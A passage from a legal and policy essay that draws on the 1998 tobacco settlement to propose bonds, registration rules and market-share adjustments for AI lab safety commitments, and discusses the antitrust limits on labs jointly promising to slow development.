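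A legislature has more freedom, since the rule against penalties applies to contracts and not to statutory fines. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines is a looser limit. A court can also punish contempt of its own orders. A large bond is therefore safest in a statute or a court-approved settlement. In an ordinary contract, the parties should rely mainly on the right to a court order.

### The rival that never signed

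A lab that accepts these terms can lose business to one that doesn't. The largest cigarette makers had the same worry in 1998, when they agreed to pay 46 states every year, with no end date, for the cost of treating smokers. New companies that hadn't signed could sell more cheaply.

The settlement deals with this by reducing the signatories' payment if they together lose more than two percentage points of market share and an independent economic firm finds that the settlement was a significant factor. The payment falls by 3 percent for each point beyond two, up to a limit, so an eight-point loss cuts a $9 billion payment by 18 percent, or about $1.6 billion. A state can avoid its share of the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that makes nonsignatories pay into escrow for every cigarette they sell. The escrow rate was originally set to rise to about 1.9 cents per cigarette before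 inflation. The escrow covers future court judgments against those companies and removes most of their price advantage.

The adjustment changes only what the signatories pay. They still can't use cartoon characters in advertisements or put up billboards, however much business they lose. The labs' clauses about rivals instead loosen the safeguards. A better clause would leave the release rule alone and reduce the bond or the yearly testing fee once an independent body had confirmed that a rival was gaining from its lower standards.

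The other half of the tobacco design is a law that covers companies that never signed an agreement. For AI, a state could require any lab that sells there to post the same bond. To enforce such a rule against foreign developers, Hadfield suggests making commercial buyers check that a model is on a national register and penalizing them if they don't. The government could then halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Her proposal requires only confidential disclosure and sets no safety standard, but the same check could cover a bond. A register would miss people who download an open-weight model and run it privately, but it would reach the cloud companies and large businesses that supply most of the revenue.

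Enforcement would still be slow. Cigarette makers disputed whether the states had enforced their escrow laws in 2003, and arbitrators did not rule until 2013, when they found that six states had not. A ten-year delay is tolerable in a dispute over money but not in enforcing a safety rule, which is another reason to keep the rule separate from the adjustment.

### Antitrust limits on a joint promise

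The labs might prefer to sign a commitment together. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does too. But antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to delay products. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for restricting competition.

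According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully hold the same opinion and say so. Signed mutual promises would be much better evidence for a future plaintiff, and a winning plaintiff can collect three times its losses.

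Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Both executives have a point, because the need for a waiver depends on the promise. Sharing test methods or reports of dangerous behavior restricts nobody's sales, and federal law already limits damages for joint research ventures that notify the government in advance. A promise to hold back a model until rivals do the same would restrict competition directly, and subscribers could sue over it even if an agency had issued guidance.

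The tobacco companies faced this antitrust problem too. A wholesaler claimed that their 1998 settlement had created a cartel, and in 2001 a federal appeals court found that the claim, if true, described an antitrust violation. The court dismissed the case anyway, because the companies had made their agreement with state governments and the law protects efforts to obtain government action. Labs could likewise each sign identical terms with the states, or they could lawfully lobby Congress together to impose those terms on all of them.
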